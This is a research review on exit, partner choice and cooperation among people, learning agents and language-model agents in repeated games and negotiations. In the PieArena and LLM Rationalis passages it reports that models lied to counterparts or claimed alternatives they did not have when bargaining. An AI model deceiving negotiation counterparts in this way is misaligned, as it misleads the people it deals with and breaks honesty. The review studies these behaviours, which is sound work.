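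People and the agents differ most clearly in their first moves. The agents that met as strangers learned to defect once and cooperate afterward. People who got a new partner every round, and so made only first moves, still cooperated 39% of the time in the first ten rounds and 28% in the last ten. Students who could stay with a partner had more reason to cooperate at a first meeting, but their early cooperation rate of 56% also includes later rounds with the same partner, so we cannot tell from it how many cooperated at first or whether some had learned to test a partner by defecting.

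The games also differed. In the students' game, the computer regularly split up good partnerships, which put cooperators back among the strangers, and the payoffs gave players less to gain from defecting and then leaving.

People also bring norms and expectations that the agents never had. Arai's participants responded to the mobility of the society they lived in, even though the experiment gave them its own cue about switching partners. An agent trained only on game payoffs has no such history, so a person and an agent may leave the same defector for different reasons. Some experiments gave people a lot of practice. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 108 participants filled 2,256 places in 94 games. They played an average of about 21 games, or 250 rounds, each, though some played only once. Their cooperation still collapsed near the end of each game, a pattern that Leung and Turrini's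 agents could not have learned without seeing the round number.

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same right to leave and the same payoffs, so they do not show how a person with good alternatives treats someone who has none. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* comes closer, because its 1,080 participants differed in wealth. Participants sought out wealthier partners and did more to keep them, which suggests that partners can depend on each other unequally even when both are free to leave.

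## Whether language-model agents use exit and partner choice as people do

Language models fall between the trained agents and people. Their training text includes much human writing about trust, fairness and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't need the points and nobody pays them. In a typical experiment, researchers describe the game in a written prompt, the model replies with a move, and a program adds the result to the next prompt. The model does not change during the game, so it can adapt only to what the prompt contains, which makes the prompt's wording part of the experiment.

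Some studies let models choose their partners, and others assign partners to them. Studies that assign partners can test whether a model treats a lasting partner differently from a temporary one, but not how it uses the freedom to leave. A model would have to treat the two differently before the threat of losing a partner could influence it.

### Agents that judge each other and cut ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave 20 agents a system called RepuNet for judging each other. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. After each meeting, an agent wrote short assessments of its partner and itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. It then decided whether to keep the partner for future rounds and whether to gossip about the partner to a third agent. The listener could drop the agent it had heard about, but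 could not form a tie with an agent it had never met.

The agents played three games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. In the second, they decided whether to join a voluntary program to save electricity, which helped everyone but inconvenienced those who joined. In the third, an investment game, one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds, a second agent invested, and the money doubled. The first agent could then keep to the proposal or break it.

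| Average cooperation in the last five rounds | Prisoner's Dilemma | Electricity program | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts described half the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic. If all agents played equally often, those described as self-interested must have cooperated at least 86% of the time under the full system, and those described as altruistic at most 18% of the time without it. The system therefore had a much larger effect on cooperation than the agents' assigned personalities.

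Agents without the system still formed ties, but only a few loose ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma and indiscriminate ones in the electricity program. The ability to form ties was not enough to sustain cooperation. It is harder to tell whether partner choice helped at all, because no version had reputations without partner choice. An agent that regularly writes down how others see it might cooperate more even if no one could cut ties with it.

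Ren and colleagues report some sorting by reputation. Cooperators with good reputations formed clusters and agents with bad reputations became isolated, though the networks shown come from single runs. Gossip contributed little, and agents that relied on their own meetings did almost as well as those that also heard gossip. In the electricity program, about 90% of gossip was positive, so agents rarely warned each other. The trained agents that had only their own memories mostly ended up in exploitation, but they could not refuse a partner, and none started with an instruction to be altruistic.

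The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma were similar with two other models. Cooperation was 95% for both models with the full system, compared with 10% for Qwen3 plus and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without it.

### Agents that keep defectors as neighbors

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) used a game much like the one in Rand and colleagues' human network experiment. Eight agents played for 16 rounds, starting with $1 each. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbor to give each neighbor 10 cents. After each round, agents chose whether to keep, drop or add ties that the program had picked. The models were small and free to use. Some groups used a single model, while mixed groups had two agents from each of four models. The ranges below cover three starting networks.

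| Share of choices that were cooperative | Groups with one model | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 94–100% |
| Llama3 | 86–100% | 87–97% |
| Gemma3 | 19–76% | 44–81% |
| Phi3 | 32–43% | 28–37% |

Mistral agents cooperated almost regardless of their neighbors, and Phi3 agents mostly defected whoever their neighbors were. The behavior of Gemma3 agents varied the most with the starting network.

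Fardnia and colleagues report how many ties agents had and how tightly the network clustered, but not whom each agent dropped. Their averages allow a rough check on whether agents shut out defectors. In the mixed groups that started with the most ties, the average rose from 6.25 to 6.5 ties per agent. Each of the eight agents can have at most seven ties, so about 26 of the 28 possible ties were in place. Even if both missing ties belonged to the two Phi3 agents, which cooperated only 28% of the time in that network, those agents still had 11 of their 13 possible ties.

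A cooperator lost 5 cents a round to each defecting neighbor and would have gained by cutting the tie. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, people facing the same kind of loss were more likely to break ties with defectors. The agents could act only on ties that the program picked, so some may have had no chance to cut ties with defectors. In single-model groups, the number of ties grew among Mistral and Llama3 agents and shrank among Gemma3 agents. Agents therefore dropped some ties where defection was common, but this does not show that they dropped the ties with defectors.

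Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 93% when told to maximize society's wealth, and 89% when told to maximize their own wealth. The increase under the selfish goal is surprising. Agents pursuing their own wealth may have cooperated to keep their neighbors, or perhaps any stated goal made these small models less likely to defect. The same goal also appeared in the questions about ties, so the experiment cannot separate its effect on partner choice from its effect on play.

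Even the neutral prompt instructed agents to decide whether to keep a neighbor "based on a neighbor's previous action." A model that dropped defectors under this prompt would partly be following instructions. To test whether a model adopts Out-for-Tat by itself, researchers would need to give it the neighbor's record without telling it to use that record.

### Choosing a group instead of a partner

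An agent can also move to a group with different rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not. Each agent then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the first group, an agent could then spend one token to add one to another member's total or subtract three from it.

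The experiment copied an earlier one with people, which provides the comparison in the first row. The table gives a selection of the models.

| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% in the final rounds | 18.3 tokens |
| Llama-3.3-70B | almost 100% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
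| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 |

Several models preferred the same group as people did, but they used it differently. People gave about five punishments for every three rewards, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. GPT-4o never punished.

The agents running on o1-mini usually chose the group without sanctions and contributed little or nothing. One explanation the model generated was that this group had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn the most. This resembles using exit to avoid retaliation. It brought little reward here because the other agents were copies of the same model and also stopped contributing. They averaged about 40 tokens a round, when they could have earned 52 if all had contributed fully.

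A model's preference for sanctions is a poor predictor of whether it will cooperate. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only about half its tokens, while GPT-4o mini joined it far less often but contributed more. The experiment also provides little evidence about how models choose individual partners, because agents' labels changed every round and they could not follow or avoid a particular agent.

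Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, describe an exit option closer to the one in the opting-out game. A player could end a match after any round and move on to a new opponent, and a limit on the total number of rounds should have made this a real choice. However, the prompt rules they print list only two actions, corresponding to cooperating and defecting, and they do not report how often agents left. Two of their three models cooperated more when repeated matches were combined with competition between teams, but this does not show how models use exit.

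### Lasting partners and strangers

People usually cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. In an earlier experiment with people, cooperation averaged 56.1% over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared these figures with results from five small open models, and none showed a similar drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon stayed above 87% in both. With changing partners, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93% to 88%, Phi's rose from 28% to 50%, and Llama's rose somewhat.

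These models may have been responding to the order of the options rather than to the game. The prompt called the two moves Blue and Yellow and listed Blue, the cooperative move, first, so a model that simply picked the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. The models in the changing-partner version also played against an agent without memory, and Gao and Raffo seem to have run each version only once per model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will value a lasting partner just because the prompt says the partner will stay.

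Newer models responded much more strongly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas. The program assigned partners, and nobody could leave. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to maximize its own points. They scaled average payoffs so that 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated.

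| | Average payoff on this scale |
|---|---|
| One round only | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with a record of their recent games | 32% |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their past partners' games | 23% |

In single rounds, the newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. With a lasting partner, all six did much better. The gap between lasting and changing partners is in the same direction as for people, although the two studies measured different things. Gao and Raffo also told their models to maximize points, so the instruction alone cannot explain why their results were so different, and the size and age of the models probably matter more.

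Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switched to the models that earned the most. This competition between models favored defection when partners met for only a single round, and the average payoff fell to 2%. It favored cooperation when partners stayed together, and the average payoff rose to 99%.

Records of past behavior helped cooperation less than lasting partnerships did. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, so they used the record to punish. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. If this also held in a game with exit, an agent might get better treatment as a newcomer than as a known cooperator, which would favor hit-and-run defection. The comparison is uncertain because agents lacked a record only at the start, and cooperation may have declined over time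 anyway. The longer record seemed to do worse than the shorter one, but the difference is small compared with the variation between games.

### Refusing to help a defector

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found a much larger effect when agents could talk about each other. In their main game, an agent decided whether to give up some of its own payoff to help a partner. The partner gained more than the helper lost, but the two never met again. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, so an agent that gave in one round needed help from a different agent in the next.

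Suppose helping costs *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, and an agent gives the next round a weight of γ compared with the present one. If others help only agents with a clean record, helping costs *c* now and brings help worth γ*b* in the next round. It pays when

γ*b* ≥ *c*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 4, an agent can benefit from helping only if the next round counts at least a quarter as much as this one. Other agents must also have some way to learn who has helped, because otherwise an agent gains nothing by helping, however much it cares about the future.

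Six of the eight models never helped when they had no information about others. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. In the version with gossip, the recipient sent everyone a message about what the giver had done, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. All eight models then helped at least 60% of the time, and five at least 94%, even though the messages could be false.

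Some of this strategic behavior came from the prompt, which described standard methods for finding an equilibrium. Without those descriptions, OpenAI's o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 still always cooperated, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2 cooperated less.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues write that agents "ostracize" a greedy agent that never helps. Ueshima and colleagues used the same word for disconnecting from a defector, but the agents in Zhu, Lin and colleagues' study could not disconnect. The greedy agent kept getting partners, but they refused to help it. This is closer to retaliation within the game than to Out-for-Tat, so it does not show that a model would leave a defector if it could.

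The results also complicate the conclusion of Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In the gossip experiment, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, refused to help when helping could not benefit them, and most of them cooperated when gossip made helping worthwhile. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused even with gossip, while some models without this training kept helping. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected in single rounds whether or not they reasoned first. Newer models seem to follow the incentives of the game more closely, which can make them either more or less cooperative.

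### Whether models use a strong alternative

A model could also use its alternatives to get better terms from a partner it stays with. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), using negotiations over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In a version where neither side had an advantage, people typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits.

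The researchers then changed the story to make one side stronger or weaker. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry. A weak buyer had no other leads and a family waiting to move. A strong seller had many interested buyers, while a weak one needed to sell during a recession. Both negotiators ran on the same model. The table gives the typical price in thousands of dollars when the prompts included details about the house and the neighborhood.

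| | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A seller in a strong bargaining position should get a higher price, and a buyer in a strong position should pay a lower one. Only GPT-4.1 mini clearly did this, and only as a buyer. o4-mini settled for a price $8,700 lower when the seller was strong than when the seller was weak. Shah and colleagues found that models generally conceded faster when they were strong than when they were weak. One of the exceptions was GPT-4.1 nano, whose buyers, without the details about the house, paid $231,000 when strong and $235,000 when weak.

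These results are weaker evidence of a mistake than they first appear, because the stories described the alternatives in words but left the price limits the same. Under the outside option principle, an alternative changes the price only if it is better than what the negotiator would get anyway. A strong buyer's other houses cost about as much as this one, so they might not have been better than an ordinary deal. However, the stories also changed how urgently each side needed a deal, and the models mostly failed to respond to this, even though someone who cannot wait should usually get worse terms. It is unclear how much better people would have done, since the human results come only from the version without a power difference.

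Some models also claimed alternatives they did not have. In the version without a power difference, o4-mini did this about 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. So a model may talk about leverage without using the leverage it has.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in business-school negotiations where each side's alternative to a deal had a definite value. The 13 models, which included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, avoided deals worth less than their own alternative 95% to 100% of the time. This is partly because candidate models had to pass an earlier test that required them to walk away when no acceptable deal existed.

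GPT-5 also negotiated against business students who had taken a course in negotiation. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 got about 60% of the gains over what the two sides would have had without a deal. It was always the buyer, though, so part of its advantage may have come from the role. In a job negotiation with several issues, where the roles varied, it got 46% and the students got 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

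These results count against Shah and colleagues' claim that better models do not negotiate better, which they based on four small models. The results do not show whether a model demands more when its alternative improves, because *PieArena* mainly compares models with each other, and a model could score well by bargaining hard in every situation. A direct test would vary only the value of one model's alternative.

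Deception was more common in *PieArena* when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in about 50% of price-only negotiations, compared with 23% of negotiations over several issues. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that claims about costs, urgency or quotes from other sellers are hard to check, so price negotiations leave more room for bluffing. A model that can invent a convincing alternative may gain some bargaining power even if it has no real one.

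### Which models the evidence covers

The models that could choose partners or groups were mostly older and smaller than the best models with assigned partners.

| What the agents could choose | Study | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Which partners to keep | Ren and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Which neighbors to keep or add | Fardnia and colleagues | Llama3, Mistral, Gemma3, Phi3 |
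| A group with or without sanctions | Piedrahita and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini, o1-preview, o3-mini |
| How to treat an assigned partner | Gao and Raffo | Small versions of Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen |
| How to treat an assigned partner | Tewolde and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B |
| How to treat an assigned partner | Zhu, Lin and colleagues | Eight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick |
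| Whether to accept a deal | Shah and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini |
| Whether to accept a deal | Zhu, Cui and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro |

All of them are older than the most capable models of late 2026. The newer models in *CoopEval* behaved very differently from GPT-4o in single rounds, so a finding that GPT-4o mini agents form cooperative clusters may not apply to a model that defects whenever it does not expect to interact with its partner again.

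If newer models follow incentives as closely with exit as they do without it, they should leave defectors and keep cooperators when good partners are hard to replace. They should also turn to hit-and-run, defecting and then leaving, when enough strangers cooperate (more than half, with the usual payoffs). This prediction comes from games in which nobody could leave and from prompts that told models to maximize their own points. An agent prompted with a different goal might behave differently, since changing a few words about the goal moved cooperation by 28 percentage points in an experiment by Fardnia and colleagues.

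## What happens when only one side can leave or the partner is weak

In nearly all the experiments so far, every player had the same right to leave and the same amount to offer. Outside the laboratory, partners differ in skill, wealth and health, and some have no other partner available. An agent that seeks the highest payoff may then do better by leaving a partner who has always cooperated.

### Leaving a partner who cooperates

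Suppose an agent is free to change partners, and everyone it might play with cooperates once a partnership is established. It earns 2 points a round with a weak partner and 3 with a strong one. Changing partners takes one round, in which it earns only 1, for instance because strangers defect at their first meeting. With *n* rounds left, staying with the weak partner earns 2*n*, and leaving for a strong one earns

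1 + 3(*n* − 1) = 3*n* − 2.

The agent earns more by leaving when more than two rounds remain. With ten rounds left, it earns 28 points by leaving and 20 by staying. It never exploits an established partner, so counting defections would not reveal the weak partner's loss.

The same arithmetic leads to sorting. If the present partner brings the agent *p* points a round, the agent gains by leaving when *n* is greater than 2/(3 − *p*).

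| Present partner | Points per round | Leaving pays with at least |
|---|---|---|
| Defector (both defect) | 1 | 2 rounds left |
| Weak cooperator | 2 | 3 rounds left |
| Slightly weak cooperator | 2.5 | 5 rounds left |
| Cooperator almost as good as a strong one | 2.8 | 11 rounds left |

An agent that maximizes its reward would leave any of these partners if enough rounds remained, because its total depends on how many points a partner brings, whether the partner is unwilling or unable to bring more. But an agent that sees only its partner's last move cannot distinguish a weak cooperator from a strong one, so it would probably keep both. Better information about partners, which helped agents avoid defectors in earlier experiments, could also help them abandon weak partners.

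Similarly, a future long enough to make cooperation worthwhile may also be long enough to make leaving a weak cooperator worthwhile. Suppose there is no fixed last round, and each round has a probability δ of being followed by another. Staying then earns 2/(1 − δ) on average, while leaving earns 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ is above one half. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, δ must exceed two thirds, a higher threshold, before steady cooperation is the best reply to Tit-for-Tat.

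A slower search protects the weak partner. If finding a strong partner takes five rounds at 1 point each, the agent should leave only with more than ten rounds left. A scarcity of strong partners has a similar effect. If one stranger in ten is strong, the rest are weak, and each change takes one round, the agent should leave only with more than 11 rounds left. Strong partners may become scarce among strangers, as cooperators do, because those who find each other have reason to stay together.

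The weak partner could also pay the agent to stay. A payment of *x* per round makes staying worth (2 + *x*)*n*, so *x* has to be at least 1 − 2/*n*, or 0.8 points with ten rounds left. If the weak partner earns 2 points a round in the partnership, paying 0.8 leaves it with 1.2. That is worthwhile if it could earn only 1 elsewhere, but not if it could earn 1.5. Partners with the worst alternatives have the most reason to pay. In a plain Prisoner's Dilemma, they can pay only by tolerating some defection.

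### Ability against generosity

People may not follow this calculation, because they also care about how a partner behaves. Raihani and Barclay had 298 people divide money with a stranger. "Rich" dividers had $2.50 and "poor" ones had $0.50, and each could give away either half (the fair choice) or a fifth (the stingy one). Another 489 people each saw what two dividers had done and chose one as a partner for a second game, in which the chooser would receive the money. The choosers knew there was a chance, 10% for some and 50% for others, that rich dividers would become poor and poor ones rich before that game.

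| Choice of partner | Chance that wealth changes | Chose rich | Chose poor | No preference | Expected from rich | Expected from poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fair | 10% | 79% | 9% | 13% | $1.15 | $0.35 |
| Both fair | 50% | 33% | 21% | 46% | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Rich stingy, poor fair | 10% | 37% | 49% | 13% | $0.46 | $0.35 |
| Rich stingy, poor fair | 50% | 12% | 74% | 14% | $0.30 | $0.75 |

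In the last row, a large majority chose the poor, fair partner. This is weak evidence that people sacrifice money for fairness, because that partner could also be expected to give more. Choosing fairness meant giving up money only in the third row, where 57% of those with a preference chose the poor partner, which is not clearly different from an even split. Still, about half of all choosers gave up an expected 11 cents for a fairer partner. Raihani and Barclay suggest that some may have wanted to punish the stingy divider by keeping them out of the next game.

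The abandonment example corresponds to the first row, where the partners differ only in how much they can give. The poor partner's generosity was little help there because the rich one was just as generous. The choosers were also picking someone new for a single game, so the experiment does not show whether they would have left a poor partner who had already treated them well.

Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) also write that a sizable share of people, sometimes a majority, choose a more willing partner even when they know they would probably gain more from an abler one. In *Evidence of Human Adaptations for Cooperative Partner Choice in a Biological Market*, Eisenbruch varied partners' productivity and generosity in economic games. People gave productivity more weight when it reflected stable skill than when it reflected luck, and men gave it relatively more weight than women did.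 People also saw more productive partners as fairer, regardless of how generous those partners actually were. If these results hold more widely, a partner with a lasting weakness may fare worse than one who has had bad luck, and may get less credit for being generous.

People also pay more attention to wealth when it varies more. Hedrih (2026), in *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones, unless wealth is highly unequal*, describes two studies in which Kawamura and Barclay showed people how 20 possible partners had shared money. Each participant could then learn either the wealth or the generosity of a new partner. In the first study, 82% asked about generosity when the 20 had differed mainly in generosity, compared with 55% when they had differed mainly in wealth. In the second, the figures were 90% and 61%, and 87% of people who had seen nothing about the 20 asked about generosity.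 The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that generosity protects weak partners less when wealth is more unequal.

Children make a similar distinction. In *Developmental Patterns in Cooperative Contexts*, children aged 5 to 10 rejected free-riders regardless of their resources, but preferred cooperators with more resources to those with fewer.

### How weak partners fare when everyone can choose

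Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, studied how such preferences affect a whole group. They put 336 people into groups of eight for 24 rounds. In each round, people played in pairs and decided how much of their money to contribute to a shared account. Half the people received 75 units a round and the other half 25. The program multiplied each contribution by 1.7 for some people and by 1.3 for others, then divided the result equally between the two partners. Every group had two people with each combination of income and multiplier.

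A partner with both advantages who contributed everything gave the other person 63.75 units, while a partner with neither could give at most 16.25. A strong partner who contributed about a quarter of their money was therefore worth as much to the other person as a weak partner who contributed everything.

In half the groups, the program rotated partners so that everyone met every type equally often. In the others, people ranked the types before each round, and the program tried to pair people who had ranked each other's type highly. They knew a partner's type but could not look up how any individual had behaved.

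About 65% of all first choices were for the strongest type. The strongest people spent 73% of rounds with each other, in pairs that lasted 9.7 rounds on average, while pairs of one strongest and one weakest person lasted only 1.4. The weakest people also spent 67% of rounds with each other, but they had ranked their own type first only 17% of the time. They mostly had nobody else to play with, so their pairings don't show whom they preferred. The people without both advantages became more likely to prefer their own type as the game went on, perhaps because they expected the strongest to reject them.

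| Share of all earnings | Rotating partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 33.6% | 51.8% |
| Weakest quarter | 20.2% | 9.0% |

Contributions fell over time when partners rotated but showed no clear decline when people could choose their partners, although the trend differed between participants from Leiden University and those recruited online. Total earnings were about the same in both versions. So partner choice seems to have supported cooperation in the population while making the weakest people poorer, a loss that an average over everyone would not have shown.

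Weak partners also got less cooperation. When people could choose partners, they contributed 71% of their money if paired with the strongest type and 51% if paired with the weakest. Disappointment was part of the reason, since people contributed more to a partner of the type they had ranked first, even after Stallen and colleagues controlled for both partners' types. In *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation*, people who had talked online likewise gave an average of 7.0 units to partners they had selected and 4.5 to those they had not.

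These results look very different from those of Debove, Baumard and André's models, in which strong individuals ended up sharing equally with weak ones. In those models, the weak could pair with each other and still have as much to divide. In this experiment, two of the weakest people earned 32.5 units each if both contributed everything, compared with 127.5 each for two of the strongest. The weakest therefore had little bargaining power with a strong partner, because they would earn so little with each other.

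In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, people's tendency to choose wealthier partners more than doubled when wealth also made cooperation more productive. Participants in both the network experiment and the one with pairs could easily see how strong others were. Stallen and colleagues suggest that people might give more weight to generosity if they could also see each person's past behavior, which would give a generous but weak person a way to stand out.

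### Helping a partner who is in trouble

Injury, illness or bankruptcy can make a strong partner weak. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, modeled how much help it is worth giving such a partner to keep them able to cooperate. In the model, the amount depends on how easily the helper could replace the partner and on whether anyone would notice the help.

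Suppose cooperation earns the helper 2 points a round, and a partnership lasts five rounds on average, so that a partner is worth 10 points. Help raises the chance that the partner survives the present round from 80% to 90%. If *f* is the chance of finding an equally good replacement, unobserved help is worth

(1 − *f*) × 0.1 × 10 = 1 − *f* points.

Keeping the partner is worth sacrificing up to 1 point if the partner is irreplaceable, up to half a point if there is an even chance of a replacement, and nothing if a replacement is certain.

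The result reverses when other people see the decision and always treat a refusal to help as a defection. Refusing would then end cooperation with both the present partner and the possible replacement, so helping is worth 9 + *f* points. Having a replacement available makes helping more valuable because the helper wants to make a good impression on them. In this example, partner choice encourages observed help only if others treat a refusal as a defection more than half the time, and otherwise discourages it.

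Pleasant and Barclay's *Mutual Cooperation Gives You a Stake in Your Partner's Welfare* tested part of this reasoning in the laboratory. As Barclay summarizes the results, people were less willing to save a partner when they had a good alternative than when they had a bad one or none. They would pay anonymously to keep a cooperative partner in the game, but were not particularly willing to pay just to increase that partner's earnings. Their help seems to have depended largely on the partner's future usefulness. Barclay adds that someone with a poor partner might even benefit from losing them if that made switching easier.

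### Judging partners after a failure

People may also become more selective when a joint effort fails. In a game about a band that records albums, 70 people each played with two robots. Players could invest in their instrument, which made an album more likely to succeed, or in marketing themselves, which increased their own profit if the album succeeded. One robot always invested in its instrument and the other always invested in marketing. The researchers fixed the dice so that some bands succeeded and others failed. People whose band had failed strongly preferred the cooperative robot for a future game, while those whose band had succeeded showed no clear preference.

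An online version with 41 usable participants found a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's willingness to join a team with one defector averaged 4.0 after a success and 2.3 after a failure. Few wanted to join a team with two defectors after either outcome.

An evolutionary model may explain this leniency. When a group needs only a certain number of cooperators, it can succeed despite a few defectors, and anyone who refuses to join misses out on the benefit. In the model, individuals that avoided defectors only after a failure often did better than those that always avoided them, especially when cooperating required little sacrifice.

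The participants in these experiments knew which robot had defected, and failure mainly made them care more about who had defected. The experiments therefore do not show that people reject cooperators after a failure. If people could see only the result, a weak cooperator might be as likely as a defector to lose their place. These games did not test this, because none of the players was willing to cooperate but weak.

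### When only one player can replace the others

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave one person in a group the power to replace the others. In each group, a central player played a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection paid 10. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 cents, and the cooperator got nothing.

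In 17 groups, the central player had to keep the same two partners. In another 29, a third partner waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the central player could replace one of the active partners with the waiting one. The partners could not leave or refuse to play.

Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if the player cooperated clearly less than the partners did and the more cooperative partner still earned more than the less cooperative one. Only one of the 17 central players with fixed partners met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who could replace their partners.

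| Average earnings per game, in cents | Fixed partners | Replaceable partners, no extortion | Replaceable partners, extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central player | 20.7 | 22.1 | 27.1 |
| Partners | 18.8 | 22.1 | 16.1 |

Extortioners cooperated 37% of the time and their partners 59%. The extortioners answered defection with defection but returned cooperation only about 43% of the time. Giving in was still the better choice, because a partner who always cooperated would average about 13 cents a game, while one who always defected would get about 10 cents and risk being replaced. In Hauk and Nagel's experiment, people who had to play after trying to leave mostly defected, but their partners could not replace them.

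Partners with a fixed central player could not leave either, but extortion was rare among them. The difference here was that the central player had someone else waiting. Kangas's theorem suggests that a right to leave would have given the partners some protection, but the experiment did not test this.

Central players replaced 51% of partners who had cooperated half the time or less, compared with 17% of those who had cooperated more. Many central players were exploiting the cooperators they kept, but a record of departures would show only a preference for cooperators. Extortioners made more than half of their earnings by exploiting a partner who stayed.

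The power to replace partners also made cooperation rise over time, and the partners' average earnings per game did not fall. But one of the three partners was always idle, so averaged over all three, they earned about 13 cents a round each, compared with 19 cents for partners who could not be replaced. Of the 29 central players, 16 did not become extortioners, so people often did not use their stronger position. All the partners could offer the same payoffs, so the experiment does not show whether central players would have dropped a weak partner who cooperated.

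None of the learning experiments described earlier gave one agent a right to leave that its partner lacked. In some, a chosen partner could not refuse, but every agent had the same right to choose. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about how a trained agent that can leave would treat a partner that cannot.

Research on cleaner fish, which feed by cleaning other fish, suggests one way a learner might come to neglect a dependent partner. *Brain morphology predicts social intelligence in wild cleaner fish* used a laboratory task in which two plates, each with one piece of prawn, stood in for the other fish. The "visitor" plate was available only briefly, while the "resident" plate stayed. A cleaner that starts with the visitor can eat from both, but one that starts with the resident may lose the visitor. *Modelling how cleaner fish approach an ephemeral reward task* gives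 simulated learners a similar choice. A learner that maximizes food has reason to make the resident wait, because the resident will still be there. The same incentive could lead an agent to treat partners who might leave better than those who will stay.

The experiments described so far also did not introduce an exit partway through an established partnership. The timing could matter for a trained agent, because it would have no experience of leaving. In the earlier example with ten rounds left, suppose a Q-learning agent values staying with its weak partner at 20 points. Its estimate for the new option to leave starts at zero, although leaving is worth 28. With a learning rate of 0.05, and assuming the agent already knows what a strong partner is worth, it would have to try leaving 25 times before that estimate passed 20. If it tried leaving in 5% of such decisions, this would take about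 500 decisions. An agent that had stopped learning before the exit appeared would keep staying. In a short test, an agent could therefore appear loyal to its weak partner only because it had not yet learned to leave.
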